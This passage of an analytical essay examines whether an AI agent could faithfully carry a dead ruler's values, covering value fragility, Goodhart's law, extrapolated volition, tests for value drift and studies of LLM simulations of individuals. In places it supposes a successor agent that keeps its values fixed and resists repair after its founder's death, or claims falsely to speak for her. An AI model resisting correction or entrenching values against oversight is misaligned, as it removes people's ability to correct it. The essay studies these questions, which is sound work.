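Any of these motives could explain the same obstruction, but agents built on them would have acted differently. An agent built on Piro's reading would have gone on bluffing Iran, while one built on the fear of a coup might have let the inspectors in as soon as the regime felt safe. Saddam was a prisoner talking to his captors, so a willing founder should be much easier to read. The archives also made one reading much less likely, which suggests that developers could use private records to settle some questions that an interview can't.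 But a developer who had only the interviews might well have accepted Piro's answer.

### Speeches made for an audience

Much of any ruler's record consists of things she said to influence someone. To raise morale, the founder might tell her troops that no foreign boot will ever touch the country's soil, and to get a bigger harvest, she might tell farmers that home-grown wheat is sacred. A model trained on such speeches could easily be more rigid than she was, because it would have no record of exceptions she was always prepared to make but never mentioned.

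The historian Stephen Kotkin, who spent 11 years studying once-secret documents for a biography of Stalin, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Stalin and other Communists spoke the same way behind closed doors as in public. He concludes that Stalin had deep convictions and acted on them. His account is a good reason to doubt that a ruler's ideology is only for show, but it is less helpful on the details a successor would need, such as how much hunger Stalin would have accepted for a given gain in steel. Stalin also had an audience in closed meetings, and they had strong reasons to agree with him, so what was said there may not have been fully sincere.

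A model that treated every speech as a performance would make the opposite mistake. Helfont notes that Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons. Saddam told his own leadership the same in the late 1990s: "We have nothing; not even one screw." By then it was true, but American analysts didn't believe it, partly because the regime had hidden weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. No fixed rule about how far to trust him would have worked for both periods.

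A ruler's deeds can mislead as well. Saddam's government supported Islamist militants abroad, and a few analysts concluded that he had become a radical Islamist. A senior American intelligence official had reasoned that a secular dictator was unlikely to have ties to al-Qaeda. Iraqi records show that Saddam still hated Islamists and suppressed them at home, but helped them abroad when it suited him. Both the analysts and the official thought he was more consistent than he was. A developer who expected a ruler's acts to follow from her principles would build the same mistake into the AI that succeeds her.

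The founder could do a lot to prevent this. She could hand over her diaries and go through her old speeches, marking the promises she never meant. She has good reason to be honest, because otherwise she will get the wrong successor. But she would know that her answers might affect how the country is governed for centuries, and she might describe the ruler she wished she had been. Saddam Hussein gave his questioners a selective version of history and disputed their evidence, though he admitted some mistakes. If the founder made many sensible compromises with foreigners but says she would never compromise with them, an agent that believed her would be more stubborn than she was. Some founders might prefer that, but the agent would then hold their ideals rather than the values they ruled by.

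### Small errors and strong optimisation

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that getting nearly all of an AI's values right may not be enough. He imagines a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be. If the developers left out the founder's belief that worship should be voluntary, an agent that understood every other detail of her religion might force people into the temples.

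*Goodhart's law* is the related idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the agent scores farm policies by the share of the country's food that is home-grown. Each policy's score equals its real value to the founder plus an error. Human officials compare twenty ordinary policies, such as irrigation and better storage. The best has a real value of 8, and no error is larger than 1, so they choose well. The agent searches a million policies, including one that forces city residents to work on farms and feeds everyone on turnips. This policy has a real value of −50, but its error is 70 because all the food is home-grown. Its score of 20 is the highest, so the agent chooses it.

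Whether a harder search ends this way depends on the distribution of errors, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out. As very large errors become more common relative to very large real gains, a harder search first becomes useless and then does harm, in some cases without limit. The founder should therefore worry less about her agent's average error than about rare policies that the agent badly overrates.

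Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result. They consider an agent that understands its environment and chooses whatever policy best achieves a fixed goal about outcomes, which a designer has given it as an approximation of her real preferences. They call the outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best that a policy chosen in complete ignorance could do. The lower one is about what a fully informed agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. In their example, a robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world.

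Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. This is true whether she writes the goal by hand or the agent learns it from her choices. Long questioning and a huge archive would give the agent far more information than a constitution could, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

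One of their conditions, that the goal is fixed, matters particularly here. Developers who find an AI system exploiting a loophole can typically repair its objective. But a successor agent that kept its values unchanged would resist such repairs after the founder's death, as she wanted.

The other is that the goal concerns outcomes. The result doesn't cover rules about the agent's own actions, so the wording of her ban could matter a great deal. An agent told to make sure no foreign soldier ever stands on her soil would have a reason to disarm every neighbouring country, or to empty the border provinces and mine them. If her only instruction were never to admit foreign soldiers, it would have no such reason, but it would also have no reason to resist soldiers who entered without permission. She would probably need some goals about outcomes as well.

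### How fragile are values?

Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* takes the worry about fragile values seriously but doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Carlsmith, a philosopher, says its supporters need to explain when and why a slightly wrong goal stops favoring the same outcomes as the right one, and that the argument applies to people as much as to machines. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity, but disagree about extreme ones. Alexander suggests that religious morality, taken far enough, would have us spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The founder's priests might share her faith and still be horrified by what an agent could make of it.

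Carlsmith then extends the argument to a single person over time. Reading a book or falling in love changes someone's values slightly. If any small difference in values were disastrous under strong optimisation, nobody could trust even their own future self with great power. He doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks plenty of people would use such power far better than an AI with random goals would. He thinks much of the apparent danger comes from imagining any one agent as a dictator that optimises extremely hard.

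If small differences in values are disastrous, a founder is right to fear changing her mind, but an agent with nearly all her values would be a disaster too. If small differences are tolerable, the agent may be good enough, but so may a sincere heir. Her best argument for the agent is that its error stays the same size, while the heirs' small changes add up over generations. But the same error can do more damage as the agent becomes more capable, so this argument works only if the agent doesn't pursue its slightly wrong goal too hard.

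She might not need much precision either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction. It might not matter if the system handles some edge cases differently from how its creators would, as long as it stops every egregious use and rarely interferes with normal life. Her ban on soldiers is similar, and she could probably put up with a few wrong decisions about army engineers. It is harder to say what approximate success would mean for her religion, because full temples might not count as success if people came for the wrong reasons.

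An agent that optimises less hard would be safer. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can prevent catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes. This fits the Forethought report's claim that AI of roughly human ability would be enough to keep a regime stable. But thousands of copies working together could find policies that no single official would think of, so the founder would have to limit the whole institution. She would also have to find the right limit without experiments that put her country at risk.

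For dilemmas that the agent can't safely think through, the Forethought report suggests choosing an option that is suboptimal but definitely not catastrophic. This is sensible when such an option exists and the agent can recognise it. But in a famine where the only available food comes with foreign guards, some founders would consider the hunger catastrophic, while others would think that of letting in the guards. An agent that had misread its founder might try to avoid the wrong outcome.

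The agent could consult the ruler while she was alive. After her death it would have to decide alone or defer to someone else, who would then hold some of the power she had refused to leave to her heirs.

### Copies of a mistake

Neither voting nor averaging can correct a misunderstanding that every copy shares. Suppose the founder would have let foreign engineers stay for 30 days after an earthquake, but her agent has misunderstood her, and its copies answer 90 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. If the scatter is independent, averaging *n* copies reduces only the scatter, so the typical error is √(60² + 20²/*n*) days. That is about 63 days for a single copy and about 60 for a hundred copies or a million.

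Agreement among the copies could hide the mistake. An official who doubted one judge might not dare to object when a thousand judges agreed. The proposed checks for drift wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because none of them compares the agent with the founder.

Human heirs also misunderstand founders, but not all in the same way, so a grandson who reads the founder's letters may notice something his mother got wrong. A founder could make similar corrections possible for her agent by preserving her letters, recordings and interviews separately from the trained system. Several teams could then build agents from the same material, using different assumptions about how she made decisions, and ask her about every case where the agents disagreed. This would expose a mistake that only one team had made, but not mistakes in the material or mistakes that all the teams shared. There could be many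 shared mistakes, since different AI models often make the same errors.

A trial period would be a more direct test. The agent could advise the founder for ten years before receiving any power, and she could correct it whenever its advice surprised her. Her own values might shift in that time, so she would have to decide which year's answers to keep. Still, she would probably notice a crude caricature over ten years of daily government. She would be much less likely to notice that the agent had mistaken her fear of conquest for pride, because both motives lead to the same advice until conquest becomes impossible or an invader arrives, and she might not live to see either.

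## The case that a faithful agent must be able to change

Even if the developers avoid all these mistakes and the snapshot is accurate on the day they take it, an agent that never departed from it might still be unfaithful. The founder has changed her mind before. Only some kinds of evidence persuade her, and she would give up some commitments long before others. These ways of revising her views are as much hers as the views themselves, and an agent that copied only the views would soon stop resembling her.

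Suppose the founder's religion closes its temples to foreigners, and she always enforced the rule. Forty years after her death, a scholar argues from the religion's scriptures that turning a stranger away from a place of worship is a sin. Suppose also that the argument is good and would have persuaded the founder, who cared more about scripture than custom. If the agent keeps the temples closed, it follows the snapshot of her values but enforces a rule she would have abolished.

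### Copying a state and copying how it changes

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, makes this idea precise for AI copies of people's personalities. A person's *state* includes her dispositions, her memories, and her current goals and commitments. Her *update dynamics* are the process by which events change that state. In slightly simplified notation:

- P(action | state, situation) is the probability that she does a particular thing.
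- K(next state | state, situation, event) is the probability that she ends up in a particular new state.

The snapshot is her state on the first day. With the snapshot and P, an agent could answer any question as she would have that day. To work out what she would think after living with the answer for ten years, it would also need K. Regular resets deliberately remove this second step, so a reset agent always meets the scholar's argument for the first time.

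Brunet expects a person's views at a given time to be much easier to copy than the way she changes them. One possible reason is that the founder's record may contain thousands of her opinions but only five or six serious changes of mind, each with several possible causes. Developers would have to infer from these few cases how she would respond to arguments that nobody has made yet.

Some of those changes probably came from living with her own mistakes. If one of her farming schemes starved a province, she may have become wary of such schemes partly because she couldn't undo the result. Brunet conjectures that if an AI knows its operators can reverse its mistakes, it will not, over long periods, show the caution and commitment of a person who has to live with hers. This assumes, among other things, that such behaviour is hard to fake. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but Brunet proposes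 an experiment that would separately vary whether an agent believes its operators can reset it and whether they actually do.

Brunet argues that no copy can keep doing what the original would have done, because different things will happen to each of them. On this view, the best copy after many years "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". It preserves the probability of each response, given the person's history and the situation, much as forecasters can predict the climate but not the weather on a given day next year. Matching only how often the person responds in a certain way would not be enough, since two rulers might compromise equally often, one when foreigners flatter her and the other when they threaten her.

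This standard is attractive but very hard to apply. Nobody can observe the other ways a person's life might have gone, so Brunet accepts that any estimate depends on limited observations and a model. Brunet also knows of no study in which judges tested a copy of a person over weeks or months. For a founder who died a century ago, any claim about how she would have changed would come entirely from the model, and no one could check it.

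### What she would want if she knew more

The agent could work out the founder's extrapolated values instead of simulating how she would have changed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's *volition* is what he wants in the deeper sense, and we find it by asking what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

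A person's extrapolated values depend on who they wish to be as well as on what they would want if they knew more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he had become more like the person he wishes he were. Similarly, a founder who persecuted a rival sect out of spite, but sincerely believed that rulers should be above spite, might find that her extrapolated values protected the sect.

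Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the founder might come to favour either of two policies depending on chance events. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would resent the foreign engineers if they came and resent their absence if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The distance is short if an afternoon with the scholar would have convinced her about the temples, medium if she would have needed years of study, and long if her present self could make no sense of the conclusion.

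Yudkowsky intended the method for humanity as a whole, and he insisted that the people who program an AI should get no larger vote than anyone else. A founder who extrapolated only herself would be using part of his method to do something he wanted to prevent. He also wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, since someone who did all her thinking alone in a padded cell might turn out very differently. The founder would therefore have to choose whom her imagined self spends the extra years with, and the choice of priests, generals or foreign philosophers could determine what that self ends up wanting.

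### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers had developed similar ideas as theories of what is good for a person. Peter Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full factual information, and vivid knowledge of himself. We then ask this idealized version of him, A+, what he would want A to want (the passage appears in Metapsychology's review of Railton's book *Facts, Values, and Norms*). Theories of this kind are called *ideal-adviser theories*.

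Ideal advisor theories ask what a person's ideal self would advise rather than what it would do, because its own actions would often be a useless example. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers someone who wants to see a film and so has good reason to look up the times. A fully informed version of him would already know them and wouldn't bother. Similarly, a founder who knew everything would have no use for border spies, but her successor would. For this reason, Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, defends an advice model over an example model.

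Smith also argues that ideal desires can justify an action only if everyone would converge on the same ones, because otherwise they would be too arbitrary. This requirement would undermine the founder's project. If people do converge, the ideal founder would give the same advice as the ideal version of the general she overthrew, and it would hardly matter whose values went into the agent. The Forethought report similarly allows that all institutions willing to do enough philosophy might end up behaving alike, in which case only those that refused could lock in whatever values they liked.

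Convergence is far from certain, though. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) expects that no one set of norms will suit all societies and all times. Smith concedes that people might not converge, and that there might then be no reasons of the kind he describes. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith's book *The Moral Problem* justifies neither the requirement of convergence nor any confidence that people would meet it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his book was wrong about what makes desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. A founder who allowed her agent unlimited reflection would be relying on convergence without knowing whether it would happen.

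### Too many advisers, or none she would listen to

Even for one person, there may be no single ideal adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes. The ideal version of her at forty may disagree with the ideal version at seventy. Choosing between them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing one against the other. The snapshot fixes the starting point of the founder's extrapolation but leaves open how long it runs, and she might reach different conclusions after ten years of further reflection than after fifty.

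His other objections concern what the adviser would have to go through. If she can judge some lives only by living them, and living one biases her judgment of the next, she would have to live each life, forget it, and finally remember them all. She might then be unable to judge any of them fairly, or might go mad. She might also look back at her ordinary self and conclude that such a limited person would be better off dead. An ideal founder who had known far richer lives might feel much the same about a small country living on its own wheat.

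One reply is to let several extrapolated versions of a person vote and bargain in a sort of parliament. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that this avoids the problem of too many voices and the need for amnesia, though it is less clear that it helps with the last objection. Someone would also have to choose the members. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random could be made up mostly of insane members. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes a simpler reply by Stephen Campbell, who says that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. I find this persuasive for practical purposes.

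A theory of what is good for someone should perhaps work in every case, but an agent trying to learn what the founder values can tolerate some error.

It is harder to explain why the founder should listen to her ideal self. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, explains the philosopher Connie Rosati's argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. To understand every option fully, the ideal self may need feelings that the real person lacks. An ideal self who felt what farm labourers go through might want to end the policy of growing all food domestically. A founder without that sympathy could reply that this is somebody else's wish, just as a person who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubts that such an ideal self is possible, since anyone changeable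 enough to appreciate very different lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If the founder wishes she were more merciful, a merciful adviser speaks for something she already cares about.

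*Against utilitarianism* quotes a further objection from David Enoch. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if the founder's values are simply whatever she values, why improve her before asking what they are? She can answer that she would call some of her own views mistakes if she knew more. That is a good answer for the diamond, and for the temples if the scholar could have convinced her in an afternoon, but it gets weaker the more the improved founder differs from the actual one.

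### Three signs of drift

An agent that may learn but must not drift needs a way to tell learning from drift. The Forethought report suggests three signs that new information has changed a better-informed copy's values. The scholar's argument is a useful case for checking these signs. It would have persuaded the founder, so a good test for drift should allow the agent to accept it.

One sign that the informed copy has gone wrong is that its wishes contradict the original values so plainly that any sensible listener would see it. If the founder wrote "No foreigner may enter a temple", a copy that wants to open the temples fails this test, though she would have failed it as well. If she wrote "Honour the scriptures", the same copy passes. Specific rules make an agent easier to predict but produce the most false alarms, a problem that courts of equity have long had to deal with.

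Another sign is that a less-informed copy, given a short, accurate summary of what the informed copy wants, is confident that the informed copy has broken a rule they never wanted broken. The result depends on the summary. "It wants to let foreigners into the temples" would probably make the less-informed copy object, while a version that included the scriptural argument might not. The report suggests that some AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy object. They would often find one even for a sound conclusion, if it was surprising. In Yudkowsky's terms, the test tends to allow changes at a short distance and block those that the founder would have accepted only after years of study. A summary long enough to explain those changes would also give a bad argument more chance to persuade the less-informed copy.

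The remaining sign of drift is that the copies' conclusions depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, or on something else they think should be irrelevant. If the scholar's argument persuades every copy in any order, it passes. This seems the fairest of the three tests, but the founder may have been sensitive to order herself. Perhaps the argument would have persuaded her in 70% of the possible orders, but not if she had just heard how foreigners once looted a shrine. The copies would then fail the test even though they were behaving exactly as she would have.

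By Brunet's standard, a faithful copy should share this sensitivity. Suppose she would have had a 70% chance of changing her mind on each of a hundred such questions. An agent that changed its mind at random 70% of the time would match her decision on about 58 of them (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). An agent that always made the more likely choice would match her on about 70, though it would be more consistent than she was. Imitating the pattern of her behaviour is therefore a different goal from making the decisions she would have made, and she would probably prefer the second agent.

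### Protection from her future self

A founder who fears changing her mind won't be reassured by an agent that changes as she would have. In old age she might have become frightened or dependent on flatterers, and an agent that perfectly copied how her values change would copy these weaknesses too. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks taking it is an excellent idea. He doesn't want that version's craving to count as a reason to give him heroin, and would rather have his current values judge his possible future selves.

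This is a sensible answer, and it gives much of the authority back to the snapshot, because the founder now decides in advance which kinds of change to accept. The founder might, for example, endorse arguments from scripture and rule out fear and flattery. The Forethought report similarly describes institutions that change only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

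The founder might also endorse no change at all. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate people only in ways they would wish, so a settled wish never to change should presumably count, and an unchanging agent would then be faithful to her. But the wish may be muddled. Yudkowsky describes Fred, who believes a diamond is in box A. Fred refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. A founder is similarly muddled if she forbids all reconsideration but would be appalled to see her agent defend a disproved story about a foreign betrayal. Her developers should ask her about such a case while she can still answer.

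The agent might also make false claims about what the founder would have wanted. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If Fred, the friend in his example, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. The founder is dead and can't protest, so her agent could open the temples in her name, and then the borders, and nobody would be in a position to contradict it.

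### The order of arguments, and bad ones

Briefing many copies with the arguments in different orders can make a single ruling depend less on order. This helps less when an agent keeps what it learns, because it encounters the arguments of its own history in only one order. Suppose the agent opens the temples, and pilgrims begin to arrive. Bandits attack them, and the pilgrims' government asks to send guards. After twenty years of thinking about its duties to strangers, the agent may find this request much more persuasive than the founder would have. If the request had come first, the agent might have refused it and then been warier of the scholar. A minister who wanted foreign troops in the country could exploit this by choosing when to raise each question.

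Some arguments will be wrong. If a flaw in the agent's reasoning makes a bad argument look good, every copy may accept it, whatever order it hears the arguments in. Even a small error rate adds up over a long reign. If the agent hears one serious new argument against its commitments each year and wrongly accepts one in a thousand, the chance that it has accepted at least one bad argument is about 26% after 300 years (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) and about 63% after a thousand. It might later notice the mistake, but it would be judging by values that the mistake had already changed.

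According to the Forethought report, an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could build weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from its other AI systems, or it could stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Values that would be incoherent on reflection could then survive because nobody reflected on them. The report expresses the hope that few institutions would do this. The filter would also block the scholar's good argument, because it has to act before the agent has worked out whether an argument is sound.

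### How much to let it revise

The founder has to decide how much her agent may change, and each extra freedom weakens what the snapshot can guarantee:

| What the agent may revise | The temples | What the snapshot still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay closed | Her policies, including the mistaken ones |
| Beliefs about facts | Stay closed, unless what scripture requires counts as a fact | Her aims, but not her policies |
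| Anything she would have accepted after a short explanation | Open, if the argument is simple enough | Aims she would recognise, if the agent predicts her well |
| Anything she would have accepted after long reflection | Open, and much else may change | Only the starting point |

The temple example shows how unclear the boundary is between factual beliefs and values, which complicates the natural compromise of letting the agent revise only its factual beliefs. The scholar made a claim about what a text requires, and that claim changes what the agent should do about something the founder cared about deeply.

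Yudkowsky suggests a different compromise, which gives distant extrapolations a strong power to stop things but only a weak power to start them. The founder's imagined wiser self could then block a cruel policy but not launch an incomprehensible one. This works less well for commitments that are themselves bans. Lifting the ban on foreign soldiers would stop a policy, but it could also start an occupation, so the founder would have to say in advance whether it counts as stopping or starting something.

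She could also do more of the revising herself. The Forethought report points out that people needn't settle all their values at the outset, and could lock them in gradually as they became more confident. If the founder spent years listening to her critics before the developers took the snapshot, the agent would have less to correct. But she would have to risk changing her mind, which may be what she wanted the agent to prevent. She could also hear only the arguments that existed in her lifetime, and the scholar's comes forty years too late. If she allows the agent to act on it, she can't be sure that her ban on foreign soldiers will survive the next argument.

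## How much of a person's judgment can a model reproduce?

Almost every way of building the successor agent relies on predicting what the founder would have said, and nobody could check those predictions after her death. But researchers have built behavioural models of thousands of living people and compared the models' answers with the people's own. A few have tried something similar with politicians and central bankers.

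### A thousand people and their simulations

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family, as well as a personality questionnaire, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each person's interview and survey answers to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and told it to respond as that person would to questions whose answers they had withheld.

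On the General Social Survey, the model picked the person's answer 72.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and a model given only demographic facts, such as age, gender and race, scored 60.4%. The participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The full model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and the participants' own consistency: (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

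Test–retest agreement is a fair benchmark, but a model could exceed it by giving a person's usual answer every time, since the person may depart from that answer on either occasion. If every question had two options and everyone gave their usual answer 88.4% of the time, they would repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time (0.884² + 0.116² ≈ 0.795). A model that always gave each person's usual answer would be right 88.4% of the time. Against that standard, the full model closed a little under half of the gap.

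The length of the interview had only a small effect on accuracy. Given only the interview, the model scored 69.4% with the full transcript and 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed four fifths of it. It scored 68.7% with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking. Adding survey answers to the interview raised accuracy by about three points. A founder who wants an accurate model would probably gain more by answering different kinds of question than by talking for longer.

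The results from the games are more worrying. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off the predictions were. The model given the interview and surveys was off by 0.29 on average, the model given only demographic facts by 0.27, and a guess of the average choice by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. So people were fairly consistent, but two hours of conversation and a long survey didn't help the model predict their choices.

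Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act on those values when something is at stake. The founder could sincerely tell an interviewer that she would share her country's wheat with a starving neighbour, and then send very little in a bad year. The games were artificial, but only in the games did participants' choices affect what they earned, which matters here because a ruler's choices nearly always leave somebody worse off.

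### Measuring a caricature

A caricature's excessive consistency and stereotyping leave traces in the statistics of a large group, and Park and colleagues measured several of them:

| Measure | Real people | Model with demographics | Model with interview and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers between people (real people = 1) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average strength of correlation between answers to different questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
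| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of effects in five psychology experiments (real people = 1) | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Excess rationality in the money games | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

Too little spread means that the simulated people resemble one another more than the real ones do. The correlations show that each simulated person's opinions are also too easy to predict from one another. Real people hold combinations of views, such as opposing abortion and favouring high taxes on the rich, more often than the simulated ones do. A model given the founder's ban on foreign soldiers might predict that she also disliked foreign doctors and foreign music, when she loved both.

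Personal information reduced most of these distortions by about half but eliminated none of them. It had no measurable effect on excess rationality, a model's tendency to choose what earns the most money instead of what people actually choose. That tendency would be a serious fault in a model of a ruler who refuses a profitable alliance out of pride.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same tendency in several other models. *Omission bias* is people's reluctance to cause harm by acting, even when doing nothing would cause more. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the refusal rates for five models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. In another test, of whether an irrelevant number would influence estimates of how many African countries there are, some models gave the right answer nearly every time.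 DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 biases and related effects found in the human sample, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

A founder might be glad to have a successor without her biases, but a bias and a value can be hard to tell apart. Psychologists may call it a mistake to withhold a vaccine that would kill ten people when the disease would kill a hundred, but a devout ruler might believe that she must never kill, however many lives it would save. A model that quietly corrected her would replace one of her values with one of its own.

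### Nineteen less encouraging studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and much else. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes to hiring algorithms and whether they would share misinformation. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it take part in the same studies.

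They scored accuracy by distance, so a model that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Average accuracy was 0.748 with the full profile, 0.746 with only demographic facts, and 0.734 with no information about the person. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Even random answers scored 0.629.

The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their models' answers. It averaged 0.197 with the full profile and 0.145 with demographics alone. The extra information therefore helped the models predict who would give higher answers, but it barely brought the models' answers closer to people's own. For example, suppose two people would answer 2 and 4. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one each time. A better-informed model that answers 3 and 5 puts them in the right order but is still off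 by one each time.

The same data suggest that the models filled gaps with demographic stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-profile models' answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of models that knew only demographic facts, and by 0.252 from those of the people they were imitating. If the founder's record didn't cover a question, her agent might give the answer it would expect from any elderly, religious head of a small state.

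The models were also biased. Their answers were more likely than those of their human counterparts to describe people as fair and trustworthy, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and less likely to describe targeted advertising as intrusive. A successor agent that favored machines more than its founder did would be a poor judge of how much power she would have wanted machines to have.

### Why the results differ

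Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure accuracy. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a model can look accurate by predicting what the average person would say. They scored how well models predicted each person's departure from the average, rather than scoring whole answers.

Suppose rulers rate policies from 0 to 100, and the average ruler gives 70 to admitting foreign army engineers after an earthquake. The founder gives it 30, which is 40 points below the average. If she usually rates policies 5 points lower than other rulers do, that explains 5 of the 40 points. The other 35 are specific to this question, although some of them may be noise that would disappear if somebody asked her again next month.

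To separate these parts, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart:

| Part of a person's departure from the average answer | Share of the variation | How much the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | About a third |
| Stable views on particular questions | 54.8% | About a tenth |
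| Noise that changed between the two occasions | 38.8% | Unpredictable |

A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of what sets people apart, while the model missed nine tenths of it. Most of these differences are thus stable but specific to the question. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than modeling each person. An earlier evaluation had rated models on one of these datasets at nearly 90% of people's own consistency, but in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the average answer alone reaches 92.6%.

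This explains some favourable results, but not those of Park and colleagues. Their full model beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, so it must have used the information about each person. They also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own participants. When the model had only demographics, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a generic model, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the generic model's 64% of the time.

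The questions are probably a larger part of the explanation. Much of the General Social Survey covers familiar subjects, and the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough to infer the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues chose their 19 studies to cover a wide range of situations, many of them new, and a personality test offers few clues to how somebody feels about a hiring algorithm. Ahn and colleagues found a similar divide within a single survey, where the model recovered about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific views on ten questions about support for policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 other questions.

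This is more encouraging for the founder than the overall averages, because her record would mostly concern policy. But it also suggests that her agent would do best on questions similar to those she had already answered, when she needs it most for questions unlike them.

A German study supports this reading. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built models of 500 people from up to 766 of their answers to a national survey, and tested them on 183 other questions from it. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation 0.590, far above the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found. In one set of runs, personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Peng and colleagues. However, many of the test questions were about things like work, housing and income, which a model can often infer from a person's other circumstances, and under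 4% were about attitudes, values and personality. The study shows that a model can fill in missing facts about someone's life, but it offers little evidence about whether a model can reproduce their values.

The choice of AI model seems to matter less. Park and colleagues used a much newer model than Peng and colleagues, but when Ahn and colleagues compared the models tried on the 19 studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at telling people apart. It may be relevant that Park and two of his team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected its data before founding the company.

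More data about a person does not always help. Zhang and Ma found that a small set of relevant facts predicted personality answers almost as well as all the data they had. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that as researchers added attributes to descriptions of imaginary people, a model's internal representations of those people became more alike. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on as many as 650 participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, and the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. Much of what the models missed was probably not in the profiles.

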